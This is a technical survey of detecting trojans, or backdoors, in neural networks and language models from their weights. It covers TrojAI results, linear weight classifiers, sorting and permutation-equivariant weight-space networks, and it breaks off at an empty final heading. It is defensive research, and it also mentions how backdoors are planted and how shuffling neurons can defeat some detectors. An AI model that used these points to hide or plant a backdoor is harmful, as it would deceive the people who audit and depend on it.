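# Detecting trojans in transformers with weight-space networks that respect neuron and head permutations

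## Trojans, weight-based detectors and the problem of neuron order

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a neural network and a particular trigger in the input activates. Without the trigger, the network works normally. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, describe a traffic-sign classifier that reads stop signs correctly unless they carry a certain sticker, in which case it reports a speed limit. In a language model, the trigger may be a word or short phrase. Attackers usually plant a trojan by poisoning the training data, which means adding the trigger to some examples and labelling them with the answer they want. They can also directly edit the weights, the numbers that training normally sets. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe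 one such method, BadEdit, which put trojans into language models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, often with success rates near 100%.

Many users now download trained models from public platforms without seeing the training data or the training run. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) notes that backdoors usually leave normal accuracy intact, so testing a model on ordinary inputs does little to reveal one. A weight-based detector instead looks for traces of the trojan in the weights, without using any inputs. The detector can be a weight-space network, which is a neural network that takes another network's weights as input. The main difficulty is that the same model can be written in an enormous number of ways by listing its neurons in different orders. Permutation-equivariant weight-space networks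 are meant to make detection independent of that order.

### The detection task

The defender has full access to a trained model's weights, but no trigger or poisoned data, and must decide whether the model contains a trojan. Xu and colleagues call this model-level detection. They distinguish it from inspecting a training set for poisoned examples, which requires a dataset that users of downloaded models rarely have, and from inspecting inputs one at a time, which can catch a trigger only after someone has used it.

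The definition is hard to apply in practice, because a network that keeps misreading one class of image may contain a trojan or may just be badly trained. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms caused by poor training were a major problem throughout TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA. The programme's test team therefore tried to make its models as accurate as possible, so that a detector could not succeed by spotting poor training.

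Most of the detectors in the following sections are meta-classifiers, meaning classifiers whose training examples are whole models. In the method Xu and colleagues set out, the defender trains a population of clean and trojaned models, labels each one, and uses a feature extractor to turn every model into a vector. The defender then trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the vector and applies it to the suspect model. Xu and colleagues took their features from the models' outputs on a small set of tuned queries, so their system does not read the weights. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) follows the same method but uses the flattened weights as features, meaning the weights written out as one long vector in a fixed order.

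This approach depends heavily on the population of models used to train the classifier. A classifier trained on only one style of trojan may learn the marks of that style and little else, which is why Xu and colleagues sampled their trojaned models from a broad distribution of attack settings. Large populations are also hard to build because, as *Data Augmentations in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) points out, each additional training example for a weight-space network is itself a network that has to be trained. TrojAI produced 19,264 models in total, about half of them trojaned, but individual rounds had far fewer. One early round on sentiment classification had 1,656 training models, and the two detection rounds on large language models had 12 and 11. Some weight-based methods don't need a population. For example, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a fixed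 statistic that picks out a word fragment of the trigger from a language model's weights without using any labelled models.

Two numbers recur in the results. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector gives a random trojaned model a higher score than a random clean one. Suppose three trojaned models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs, eight are in the right order, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation 1.0. Cross-entropy also grades the stated probability. If y is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one, and p is the detector's probability of a trojan, the penalty for that model is

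−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

and the score is the average over models, lower being better. Always answering 0.5 costs 0.69. Giving a clean model a probability of 0.9 costs 2.3, giving it 0.999 costs 6.9, and giving it 1 costs infinitely much. Huster and colleagues minimise the same quantity to train their classifier.

The two measures can disagree. A detector that assigns every trojaned model a trojan probability of 0.4 and every clean one 0.3 has a perfect AUC, yet it classifies every model as clean at the natural threshold of 0.5. TrojAI first used cross-entropy as its main measure. Early detectors often classified models correctly but gave poorly calibrated probabilities, and the teams spent much of their time on calibration, so the programme switched to AUC. This makes methods easier to compare, but a high AUC does not by itself give a buyer a usable threshold.

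### One function, many weight vectors

A small example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Neuron A computes max(0, x₁ + 2x₂), neuron B computes max(0, 3x₁ − x₂), and the output is 4A + 5B. Flattening the weights of the first layer and then the second gives six numbers. The order of A and B is arbitrary, however, and the table shows what happens at the input (1, 1) when B comes first.

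| Order of the neurons | Flattened weights | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (1, 2, 3, −1, 4, 5) | 3, 2 | 4·3 + 5·2 = 22 |
| B, then A | (3, −1, 1, 2, 5, 4) | 2, 3 | 5·2 + 4·3 = 22 |
| Swapped in the first layer only | (3, −1, 1, 2, 4, 5) | 2, 3 | 4·2 + 5·3 = 23 |

The first two vectors differ in all six positions, yet they compute the same output for every input. The third shows the condition for this: the outgoing weights have to move with their neuron. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, credit the observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who published it in 1990, and write it with a permutation matrix P, a matrix that only reorders. Replace the first weight matrix W₁ by PᵀW₁ and the second, W₂, by W₂P. The nonlinearity σ acts on each neuron separately, so it makes no difference whether the reordering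 comes before or after it, and

W₂P σ(PᵀW₁x) = W₂PPᵀ σ(W₁x) = W₂ σ(W₁x).

This is a problem for a linear classifier on flattened weights, which has one coefficient per position. Position 1 holds a weight of neuron A in one copy and a weight of neuron B in the other. The classifier can give both copies the same score for every choice of weights only if positions 1 and 3 share a coefficient, as do 2 and 4, and 5 and 6. Its score then depends only on three sums (here 4, 1 and 9), so it can't take into account which weights belong to the same neuron.

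Transformers have the same freedom in more places. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a decoder-only language model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). An embedding matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, turns the text into vectors. These vectors enter the residual stream, a running vector per token that every block of the model reads from and adds to. Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer moves information between tokens through several heads that work in parallel. In each head, the query and key matrices together determine how much one token draws from another, the value matrix determines what it draws, and the output matrix writes the result back into the residual stream. The feed-forward layer processes each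 token separately, using one matrix to map the stream to a wide row of hidden neurons and another to map them back. After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token. Feed-forward neurons can change places exactly as A and B did. Whole heads can too, because the layer adds up their contributions. Each head also allows a continuous change of basis that leaves its computation intact.

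GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, has 3,072 hidden neurons in each feed-forward layer, according to Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*. The neurons in one layer can be ordered in 3,072! ways, or about 10^9381. The model has twelve of these layers, and each can be reordered independently, so the feed-forward neurons alone allow more than 10^112,000 arrangements. The twelve attention heads in each block can also be ordered in about 479 million ways.

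How much neuron order varies between models depends on where the models come from. Nothing aligns the neuron order of two models trained from different random starting weights. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with their neurons in the same order, and Reese and colleagues found that their weights then move rather little, which made weight analysis considerably easier. A good result on such models may therefore be no evidence that a detector can handle reordered neurons. A defender also can't count on a shared order in practice, because an attacker can shuffle a model's neurons before release without changing what the model does.

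### Invariance and equivariance

Write θ for the weights and g for a reordering that preserves the function. A detector r that returns one score for the whole model should satisfy

r(gθ) = r(θ).

This is invariance: the score is the same whichever of the equivalent orderings the defender happens to receive. A method F that returns one number for every weight, such as the probability that an attacker changed it, should satisfy

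F(gθ) = gF(θ).

This is equivariance, which means that reordering the weights reorders the output in the same way. In the small network, suppose the attacker altered the weight of 3 that leads into neuron B. That weight is third in one flattened vector and first in the other, so a correct map of suspicious weights must mark the third position in one and the first in the other. An invariant map would mark the same position both times and be wrong at least once. Wolanowsky and colleagues have tasks of both types, though neither concerns trojans. The invariant task is to tell whether someone has fine-tuned a language model, and the equivariant task is to tell which of its weights the fine-tuning changed.

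Whole-model detectors also need equivariant layers. A chain of these layers is itself equivariant, and pooling over neurons at the end makes the result invariant. The layers before the pooling can then compare individual neurons and their connections.

### Four ways to deal with order

One remedy is to add reordered copies of each model to the detector's training data, with the same label as the original, in the hope that the detector will learn to ignore order. The copies take almost no compute to make, but any practical number of them covers only a tiny fraction of the orderings above.

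Another approach is to align the models by choosing a reference model and reordering every other one to match it as closely as possible. An ordinary classifier can then process the aligned weights. Finding the match is difficult because the best order for one layer depends on the order of its neighbours. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* that removing the symmetry in this way often requires solving large matching problems that are NP-hard or otherwise very computationally demanding.

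The defender can also compute features that do not depend on neuron order, such as the mean, spread or singular values of each weight matrix, or its weights sorted by size. These features usually take little compute, and trojan detectors have used them widely. However, Reese and colleagues report that detection from them becomes less accurate as models grow.

The last option is to build the symmetry into the weight-space network by tying its parameters together so that every layer is equivariant, whatever values the parameters take in training. The network then doesn't have to learn anything about order, but its design is more complicated and has to be worked out for each type of input network.

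Navon and colleagues compared three of these remedies on a task unrelated to trojans. Each input was a small network trained from its own random start to store one image, and the detector had to name the image's class from the network's weights. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Method | Handwritten digits | Clothing images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network on flattened weights | 17.6% | 19.9% |
| With reordered copies | 29.3% | 22.8% |
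| With alignment | 59.0% | 47.8% |
| Equivariant network (DWSNets) | 85.7% | 67.1% |

*Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports the same weakness in augmentation on similar tasks, where plain networks struggled to fit even their training data, and struggled more when reordered copies were added. The paper also tests order-free features for ranking small image classifiers by accuracy from their weights. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation, simple weight statistics scored 0.915 on one collection of classifiers and 0.843 on another, while the best equivariant network scored 0.934 and 0.931. The value of built-in symmetry therefore varies a good deal with the property in question. Accuracy seems to show in the overall distribution of the weights, while the content of a stored image depends on how particular neurons connect.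 It is not obvious in advance whether a trojan is more like accuracy or more like image content in this respect.

### Ignoring too much

A method can also fail to detect changes that matter. The six weights of the small network have 720 possible orderings, which compute 360 different functions. Sorting maps all of them to (−1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5), although only two compute the original function. For example, sorting cannot distinguish the original network from the one in the third row of the first table, which outputs 23 where the original outputs 22.

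*Neural Functional Transformers* (2023) uses the term false symmetries for rearrangements that alter the function, such as moving a weight into another layer. It proposes minimal equivariance as the standard, meaning that a weight-space layer should respect the true reorderings and no others. Plain self-attention over individual weights does not meet this standard because it treats the weights as an unordered set. Zhou and colleagues deliberately accepted excess symmetry in one version of their network, which treats input and output neurons as unordered too. They call this assumption "typically too strong", but it reduces the number of parameters. On the second collection of classifiers, this version scored 0.856 and the more exact version scored 0.931, although the more exact version also had about 1.4 times as many parameters. Position labels on the inputs and outputs can restore the lost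 distinction, and with them the smaller version often did as well as the more exact one or better.

The same trade-off appears in work on trojans. A TrojAI team from the research institute SRI made its detectors invariant to the order of a model's layers as well as its neurons, so that they would work on unfamiliar architectures. But swapping two layers generally changes the function a model computes. The team acknowledged that ignoring layer order may be too strong an assumption, and gave it as one possible reason the detectors often fell short of the leading results.

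Attention makes it harder to get the set of symmetries exactly right. Kozyra and Bronstein show that one earlier graph encoding of transformers treated exchanges of coordinates between heads as symmetries, although they change the function, and excluded reorderings of the value coordinates within a head, which leave the function unchanged.

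## Linear classifiers on flattened and sorted weights

The simplest weight-based meta-classifier ignores the structure of the input network. It multiplies each weight by its own coefficient, adds the products and treats a high total as a sign of a trojan. Huster and colleagues built a detector this way, with a few additions. On three of the six TrojAI rounds where they compared it with other methods, its AUC equalled or beat all of theirs. A permutation-equivariant detector is much harder to design, so it should outperform this one to justify the effort.

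Huster and colleagues tested whether trojaned models have larger weights, since such models must react strongly to a small trigger. For the ResNets (a common family of image classifiers) in TrojAI's round 11, they computed the Frobenius norm of each tensor (an array of parameters, such as a weight matrix or a layer's biases). This norm is the square root of the sum of the tensor's squared entries. The average norms of clean and trojaned models overlapped so much that a threshold on them was right only half the time. But a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, reached 64% accuracy on held-out models when given the norm of every tensor separately. The weights evidently held some information about the trojans that the average norm did not capture. Training a classifier on the weights themselves removes the need to guess which property of the weights matters.

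### The method step by step

Each coefficient applies to one position in the flattened weights, so all the models must have the same layers in the same arrangement, with tensors of the same sizes. If a few tensors differ, for example because the models have different sets of classes, Huster and colleagues leave them out. Each architecture needs its own classifier, trained from scratch.

Huster and colleagues first choose which tensors to use. They train a separate small classifier on each tensor, measure its AUC on held-out models over several random splits, and keep the 25 tensors with the highest average AUC. Without this step, large tensors could supply most of the selected weights through size alone. A token embedding matrix may have 20 million values and a normalisation layer only 64, even if those 64 are more informative.

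They then choose individual weights within those tensors. For the weight at position k, they compute the AUC that a detector would have if it used this one number, and rank the weights by

σₖ = |AUCₖ − 0.5|.

An AUC of 0.1 is as useful as one of 0.9, because the classifier can give that weight a negative coefficient. The top 1,000 weights become the features. This criterion favours weights that are consistently higher or consistently lower in trojaned models, which is the only kind of relationship a linear classifier can use. If a weight were near 0 in clean models and equally often +1 or −1 in trojaned ones, its AUC would be 0.5 and the method would discard it, even though its absolute value would identify every trojaned model.

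Two adjustments make the models' weights easier to compare. Normalisation divides each tensor by its standard deviation, or the whole flattened vector by a single standard deviation. Reference subtraction applies when all the models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. It subtracts the pretrained weights from each model's weights, position by position, leaving only the changes from fine-tuning.

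Subtraction alone moves all models by the same amount, so, as Huster and colleagues point out, it can't make the two classes easier to separate linearly. It helps when combined with normalisation. Write a fine-tuned tensor as R + D, where R is the ancestor's tensor and D is the change. Without subtraction, the divisor is the standard deviation of R + D. Since D is small, this is almost the same for every model, and dividing by it does very little. If the subtraction comes first, the divisor is the standard deviation of D, so two models whose weights changed in the same pattern, one by twice as much as the other, have identical features. Leaving out the subtraction lowered the AUC from 0.96 to 0.90 on round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 on round 15. It made no difference on the two reinforcement-learning rounds, presumably because those models started from random weights and had no ancestor to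 subtract.

The last step is logistic regression. If x is the vector of 1,000 selected features, c the coefficients and b a constant, the probability of a trojan is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c·x + b)).

Training minimises cross-entropy. With 1,000 features and fewer than 300 models, some choice of coefficients will nearly always separate the training models perfectly, so a perfect fit is little evidence that the classifier will work on new models. To reduce overfitting, a regularisation term penalises large coefficients. For the TrojAI rounds, Huster and colleagues set its strength by holding out a random tenth of the models 30 times and choosing the value with the lowest average cross-entropy on the held-out models.

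An optional sorting step makes the features independent of neuron order. It flattens each tensor and sorts its entries from smallest to largest, so the features are very fine quantiles of the weights, with the smallest weight first and the median in the middle. Reordering neurons or attention heads only moves entries within a tensor, so the sorted list stays the same. A change of basis inside an attention head alters the values themselves, so it can still change the sorted list. Huster and colleagues also tried sorting along particular dimensions, using singular vectors, and aligning the models beforehand, but none of these reliably did better than plain sorting.

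### Results on the TrojAI rounds

In most TrojAI rounds, teams trained their detectors on a public set of models and submitted them to a server, which tested them on unseen models. Huster and colleagues submitted seven configurations. The base one uses the reference and normalises each tensor, but does not sort.

| Round | Input networks | Training models | AUC | Cross-entropy | Best competing AUC |
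|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detectors | 144 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classifiers | 288 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detectors | 121 | 0.52 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement-learning agents | 238 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question-answering models | 120 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement-learning agents | 222 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

The competing scores come from different teams, which generally tailored their methods to each round, while Huster and colleagues ran the same procedure on every round. Their detector's cross-entropy results are weaker. On round 16 it ranked the models fairly well, but its cross-entropy was the same as it would have been if it had answered 0.5 every time. On round 13 its cross-entropy was considerably higher, which means that the detector was often confident and wrong.

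Round 9, an earlier set of language models, was harder. It combined three tasks (finding names in text, judging sentiment and answering questions) with three transformers (RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ELECTRA). Huster and colleagues therefore had to train nine classifiers on 210 models, about 23 each, and many of the classifiers performed poorly. The organisers had since released the round's test models, so the researchers added these to the training set, which gave each classifier roughly 90 models. On a further held-out set, all nine classifiers reached an AUC of at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77.

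A shortage of training models is therefore only part of the explanation. Round 15 also used question-answering models, with about 40 per architecture, and the detector scored 0.97 there. Huster and colleagues point to spare capacity as another possible factor. On round 9's question-answering task, the hardest of the three, they had better results on DistilBERT and ELECTRA than on the more complex RoBERTa. Reese and colleagues' explanation is that when a network has far more parameters than its task requires, a trojan can sit in weights that hardly matter for normal work, where its changes are hard to distinguish from random variation. In a network that needs all its capacity, a trojan has to alter weights that matter. One round with three architectures is weak evidence for this, particularly as the architectures also differ in their pretraining. If this explanation is right, large general-purpose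 models doing narrow tasks would be especially difficult to check. Huster and colleagues suggest that developers could make poisoning easier to notice by choosing models no larger than the task needs.

### When sorting helps and when it hurts

The TrojAI image and language models in these rounds all started from standard pretrained models. For comparison, Huster and colleagues used models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge (TDC22), a competition whose trojans were meant to evade detection. It provided 250 labelled image classifiers for each of four tasks, half of them trojaned and all trained from random starting weights. They held out a tenth of the models in each of several trials and averaged the AUC across trials. The table compares these results with those for round 11, with and without sorting.

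| Population | Architecture | Task | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch (TDC22) | Convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| From scratch (TDC22) | ResNet | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| From scratch (TDC22) | ResNet | CIFAR-100 photographs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| From scratch (TDC22) | Vision transformer | Traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Shared ancestor (round 11) | MobileNet | Street-scene images | 0.96 | 0.94 |
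| Shared ancestor (round 11) | ResNet | Street-scene images | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Shared ancestor (round 11) | Vision transformer | Street-scene images | 0.98 | 0.81 |

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them with attention, much as a language model processes tokens. On vision transformers trained from scratch, sorting the weights raised the detector's AUC from 0.44, no better than guessing, to 0.90. On vision transformers with a shared ancestor, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.81.

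A tensor with two weights shows why. Suppose both weights are 0.2 in a shared ancestor, clean fine-tuning raises the first to 0.3, and trojaned fine-tuning raises the second to 0.3. The clean models have (0.3, 0.2) and the trojaned ones (0.2, 0.3), so either position separates them perfectly. Sorting turns both into (0.2, 0.3) and removes the difference. Now suppose the models are instead trained from scratch, with their neurons in arbitrary order, and a trojan tends to produce one unusually large weight. Clean models have 0.2 and 0.3 in either order, and trojaned ones have 0.2 and 0.5 in either order. A linear classifier that uses only one position of the unsorted pair can do only moderately well, because the large weight is there only half the time. After sorting, the large weight is always in the second position.

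Huster and colleagues offer the same explanation for the shared-ancestor models. Pretraining probably taught them all to represent concepts similarly, so a given weight position means much the same thing in each. Reese and colleagues explain this geometrically. Models repeatedly fine-tuned from one source tend to stay in the same basin of the loss landscape, while models trained from scratch end up in many different basins. Detecting trojans in attention models therefore doesn't require built-in symmetry if all the models share an ancestor and nobody has changed the neuron order, since a linear classifier on flattened weights can be enough. This case is also realistic. TrojAI's designers had in mind an attacker who downloads a public model, fine-tunes a trojan into it and uploads it again under a similar name.

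The comparison is not controlled, however, because the two sets of vision transformers differ in task, trojans and number (250 against roughly 96) as well as in starting weights. The size of the loss from sorting is also uncertain. On the TrojAI server, the sorted configuration scored 0.99 on round 11, the same as the unsorted one, and Huster and colleagues do not explain why their results by architecture are so much lower. On round 15, sorting reduced the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81, but another sorted configuration, which normalised the model as a whole instead of tensor by tensor, scored 0.95. Sorting seems to lower the AUC when models share an ancestor, but how much depends on the other settings.

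The unsorted method sometimes works on models trained from scratch. It scored 1.00 on the CIFAR-100 ResNets. On the two rounds of reinforcement-learning agents, which also started from random weights, it scored 1.00 and 0.89, while the sorted version scored 1.00 and 0.87. In an older experiment, Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, also had some success without putting the neurons in a common order. He trained classifiers on the flattened weights of small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Each network had 4,364 parameters and had been trained on volunteers' computers to imitate one of five simple machines. In the backdoored versions, a particular sequence of three commands inverted the next three outputs. With 800 clean and 800 backdoored networks per machine for training, a simple classifier called naive Bayes reached at least 99% accuracy on three machines, but only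 61% and 55% on the other two.

A detector could succeed without a common order in at least two ways. First, some parameters have a fixed order, such as the output layer's biases, which follow the order of the classes or actions. Second, if a trojan shifts or widens the distribution of values in a whole tensor, every position in that tensor provides a little evidence, whichever neuron is there. Naive Bayes usually fits a separate mean and spread to each feature for each class, so it can detect a change in spread that a linear classifier would miss. That may be why it beat the other classifiers on most of Clemens's machines. Neither Clemens nor Huster and colleagues tested these explanations.

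Sorting discards the information about which neurons each weight connects, but linear classifiers on sorted weights still reached AUCs of 0.87 to 1.00 on all four TDC22 tasks. At least in these populations, trojans left clear traces in the overall distribution of the weights, as accuracy does, and so resembled accuracy more than a stored image in this respect. An equivariant detector could improve on the results for digits and traffic signs, but not on those for the two ResNet tasks, which leave no room for improvement.

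Sorting protects against shuffled neurons only if no earlier step depends on their order, and subtracting a reference does. If an attacker shuffles the neurons of a fine-tuned model, subtraction compares each weight with an unrelated weight of the ancestor, and sorting the differences afterwards can't repair this. One configuration avoids the problem by sorting the weights without using a reference. It scored 0.92, 0.98 and 0.91 on rounds 10, 11 and 15, compared with 0.96, 0.99 and 0.97 for the unsorted base configuration. The sorted configuration's lower scores are the fairer standard for an equivariant detector to beat when models may have been shuffled. A defender who has the public ancestor might also be able to restore the original order, because each neuron should still closely resemble its counterpart there, but Huster and colleagues report no tests on deliberately shuffled models.

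### Triggers and models unlike the training set

A detector will eventually be used on a trojan that its training population did not include. Huster and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem with 400 classifiers that they trained from scratch on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Some were three-layer fully connected networks and others were five-layer convolutional networks. The trojaned models responded either to a checkerboard pattern, which makes a small total change to the image, or to a watermark, which changes each pixel only slightly. Both triggers worked every time, and the trojaned models were as accurate on normal images as the clean ones. The researchers trained the detector on models with one type of trigger and tested it on models with the other, using different clean models in each set.

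| Architecture | Trained on | Tested on | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

With sorting, three of the four results are close to perfect and the weakest, 0.83, is far above chance, so the detector must have learned something that the two kinds of trojan have in common. The unsorted results provide little evidence about transfer, because on these models the unsorted detector also performed very poorly with familiar triggers.

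On TrojAI's round 13, all seven configurations scored between 0.51 and 0.56. Huster and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, since the training and test models differed in both their triggers and their general distribution. The base configuration scored 0.96 on the object detectors of round 10, so object detection itself was not the obstacle. Round 13's models were more varied, though. NIST, the US standards institute that generated the round's training data, reports in *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023) that the models were trained on images from two sources: aerial photographs from DOTA_v2 and synthetic pictures based on Cityscapes street scenes. The round also had only about 40 training models per architecture, but so did round 15, where the detector did well.

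The Fashion-MNIST experiment changed the trigger but kept the task, architectures and training procedure fixed, so its good results don't show that the detector can handle a shift as broad as round 13's. Its networks were also trained from scratch, whereas the round 13 models started from pretrained ones. Sorting made no real difference on round 13, which suggests that neuron order was not the main difficulty. An equivariant detector trained on the same models could have the same problem, because accounting for symmetry makes equivalent copies of a model look alike without making different kinds of trojan more similar.

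Only one method scored above 0.8 on that round. It used a form of trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that activates the hidden behaviour. This takes much more computation than reading the weights, but it tests the suspect model directly and depends less on the model resembling earlier examples. It can also recover the trigger, while a weight classifier gives only a probability. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models became larger.

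### How many models the detector needs

On the TDC22 models, Huster and colleagues found that the method generally needed about 50 training examples, though a handful were enough for a few architectures. On Fashion-MNIST, 20 examples were enough for an AUC above 0.95 with sorting. These training sets are small for machine learning, but each example is a trained model, and the defender needs a new set for every architecture.

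The method would not work with far fewer models, partly because it selects individual weights. Suppose the chosen tensors hold ten million weights, none of which is related to trojans. With 25 clean and 25 trojaned models, the 1,000 weights with the most extreme AUCs would still all have AUCs above about 0.82 or below about 0.18 by chance. With 125 models of each kind, the limits would be about 0.64 and 0.36. More models therefore make it easier to tell a weight that carries evidence from one that looks informative by chance.

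The problem is severe when there are very few models. Suppose we rank six clean and six trojaned models by the value of a single weight. If that weight is unrelated to trojans, the 924 possible orderings of the labels are equally likely, and two of them separate the classes perfectly. About one irrelevant weight in 462 would then look like a perfect detector, or more than 20,000 in a model with ten million weights. TrojAI's detection rounds on large language models had training sets no larger than this, and the models had far more weights. A network that shares its parameters across neurons has fewer separate coefficients to fit and can treat the many neurons of one model as examples of the same kind of object, though equivariance alone doesn't remove the problem.

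### Nonlinear meta-models

A year before the linear method appeared, *Detecting Backdoors with Meta-Models* (Langosco, Alex and colleagues, 2023) trained a neural network to detect trojans from weights. It used about 4,000 clean and trojaned convolutional networks that classified CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The detector was more than 99% accurate when the test triggers came from the same distribution as the training triggers, and had some success on unfamiliar ones. The paper is now mainly of historical interest as an early demonstration that a trained network can detect trojans from raw parameters. The input networks were small and lacked the attention layers of a transformer, and there were about 80 times as many of them as the 50 models that the linear method typically needs.

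*Pre-training Meta-models for Interpretability* (Dordevic, 2023), a Cambridge thesis that Langosco co-supervised, shows how the group approached such models, although its tasks do not involve trojans. Dordevic flattens the weights of an input network layer by layer, cuts the resulting vector into chunks and feeds these to a transformer as tokens. Learned position codes can mark where each chunk belongs. The design is not invariant to neuron order, so Dordevic adds reordered copies of the input networks to the training data. Dordevic wanted a method that would extend easily to other architectures, and the existing equivariant network of Navon and colleagues handled only fully connected networks.

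Augmentation can work well if the defender has enough models and computing power. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) replaced the later part of a pretrained image classifier with random weights and retrained it 60,000 times, each time to recognise a randomly chosen class from ImageNet's 1,000. A transformer then predicted the class from the retrained weights. The correct class was among its top ten predictions 47% of the time without augmentation and 86% with it, and accuracy kept improving up to 400 reordered copies of each model. This gain is much larger than the one in the stored-image experiments, though the task and scale were very different.

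Atkinson also tested what the transformer had learned by reordering neurons without moving their outgoing weights. This scrambles what the network computes but preserves each layer's overall statistics. Scrambling one layer lowered the transformer's accuracy, though it stayed well above chance, and each additional scrambled layer lowered it further. The transformer had apparently learned to use both the connections between neurons and the cruder statistics that sorting preserves. It had 400 million parameters but examined only 400,000 weights. At the same ratio, a detector for GPT-2 Small would need about 124 billion parameters.

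## Equivariant layers for simple networks: DWSNets and neural functionals

Equivariant layers make reordered copies like Atkinson's unnecessary. In early 2023, Navon and colleagues published networks built from such layers, called DWSNets (deep weight-space networks), and Zhou and colleagues published theirs, called neural functionals. Both designs take simple feed-forward networks as input, in which each layer feeds only the next.

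### One matrix, four parameters

Suppose the rows and columns of a weight matrix X can be reordered independently. A linear layer turns X into a new matrix of the same shape, where each entry is a weighted sum of all the entries of X. An unrestricted layer needs one coefficient for every pair of old and new entries. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, so the layer needs 10^12 coefficients.

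Equivariance forces most of these coefficients to be equal. If a reordering can carry one pair of entries onto another, the two pairs must have the same coefficient. This leaves only four cases. The old entry is in the same position as the new one, elsewhere in the same row, elsewhere in the same column, or in a different row and column. The layer therefore has four parameters, whatever the size of the matrix, and it can be written as

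L(X)ᵢⱼ = a·Xᵢⱼ + b·rᵢ + c·sⱼ + d·m,

where rᵢ is the mean of row i, sⱼ the mean of column j and m the mean of the whole matrix. Navon and colleagues took this layer from a 2018 paper by Hartford and colleagues on data with two unordered axes. It is also fast, because the means need computing only once. For an n by n matrix the work grows as n², compared with n⁴ for an unrestricted layer.

In the small network with neurons A and B, the first weight matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, −1). The table shows the layer applied to this matrix with a = 1, b = 2, c = 4 and d = −4.

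| Weight | Entry | Row mean | Column mean | Overall mean | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to A | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 7 |
| Input 2 to A | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Input 1 to B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 8 |
| Input 2 to B | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | −2 |

The output matrix has the rows (7, 2) and (8, −2). If B comes first, its row mean moves with it, while the column means and the overall mean stay the same. The output is then (8, −2) followed by (7, 2), the same rows in the new order. A layer that added the top-left entry to every position would not be equivariant, because it would add 1 in the original order and 3 in the new one.

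### Neurons that link two matrices

In a whole network, the rows of one weight matrix must be permuted together with the columns of the next. An equivariant layer can therefore include more terms than if the matrices permuted independently, because it has to be equivariant to fewer permutations.

Take the weight in matrix i that runs from neuron k to neuron j. In the layer of Zhou and colleagues, leaving out biases, its new value is a weighted sum of

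- the weight itself;
- the mean of all weights into j, and the mean of all weights out of k, both from matrix i;
- the mean of all weights out of j, from matrix i + 1;
- the mean of all weights into k, from matrix i − 1;
- the overall mean of every matrix in the network.

The third and fourth items exist only because adjacent matrices share a permutation. They give the layer information about what else the two neurons do. Zhou and colleagues prove that every linear map with this equivariance has this form. Each matrix has its own coefficients, so a network with L matrices requires L² + 5L − 2 coefficients, regardless of the matrices' width. This is 4 for one matrix and 22 for three. Each bias moves with its neuron and adds a few more terms.

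This count is for layers that treat the network's inputs and outputs as unordered too. DWSNets respect only the reorderings of hidden neurons, which is more exact, but they need separate parameters for every input and output. The part of the layer that maps the first matrix to itself has 2n² parameters for n inputs. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 input values, that is about 19 million parameters. At the output, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give 5 billion. Navon and colleagues reduce the number of parameters by first compressing the inputs and outputs into fewer dimensions. Zhou and colleagues' smaller version, which uses position labels, avoids these extra parameters.

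### From layers to a verdict

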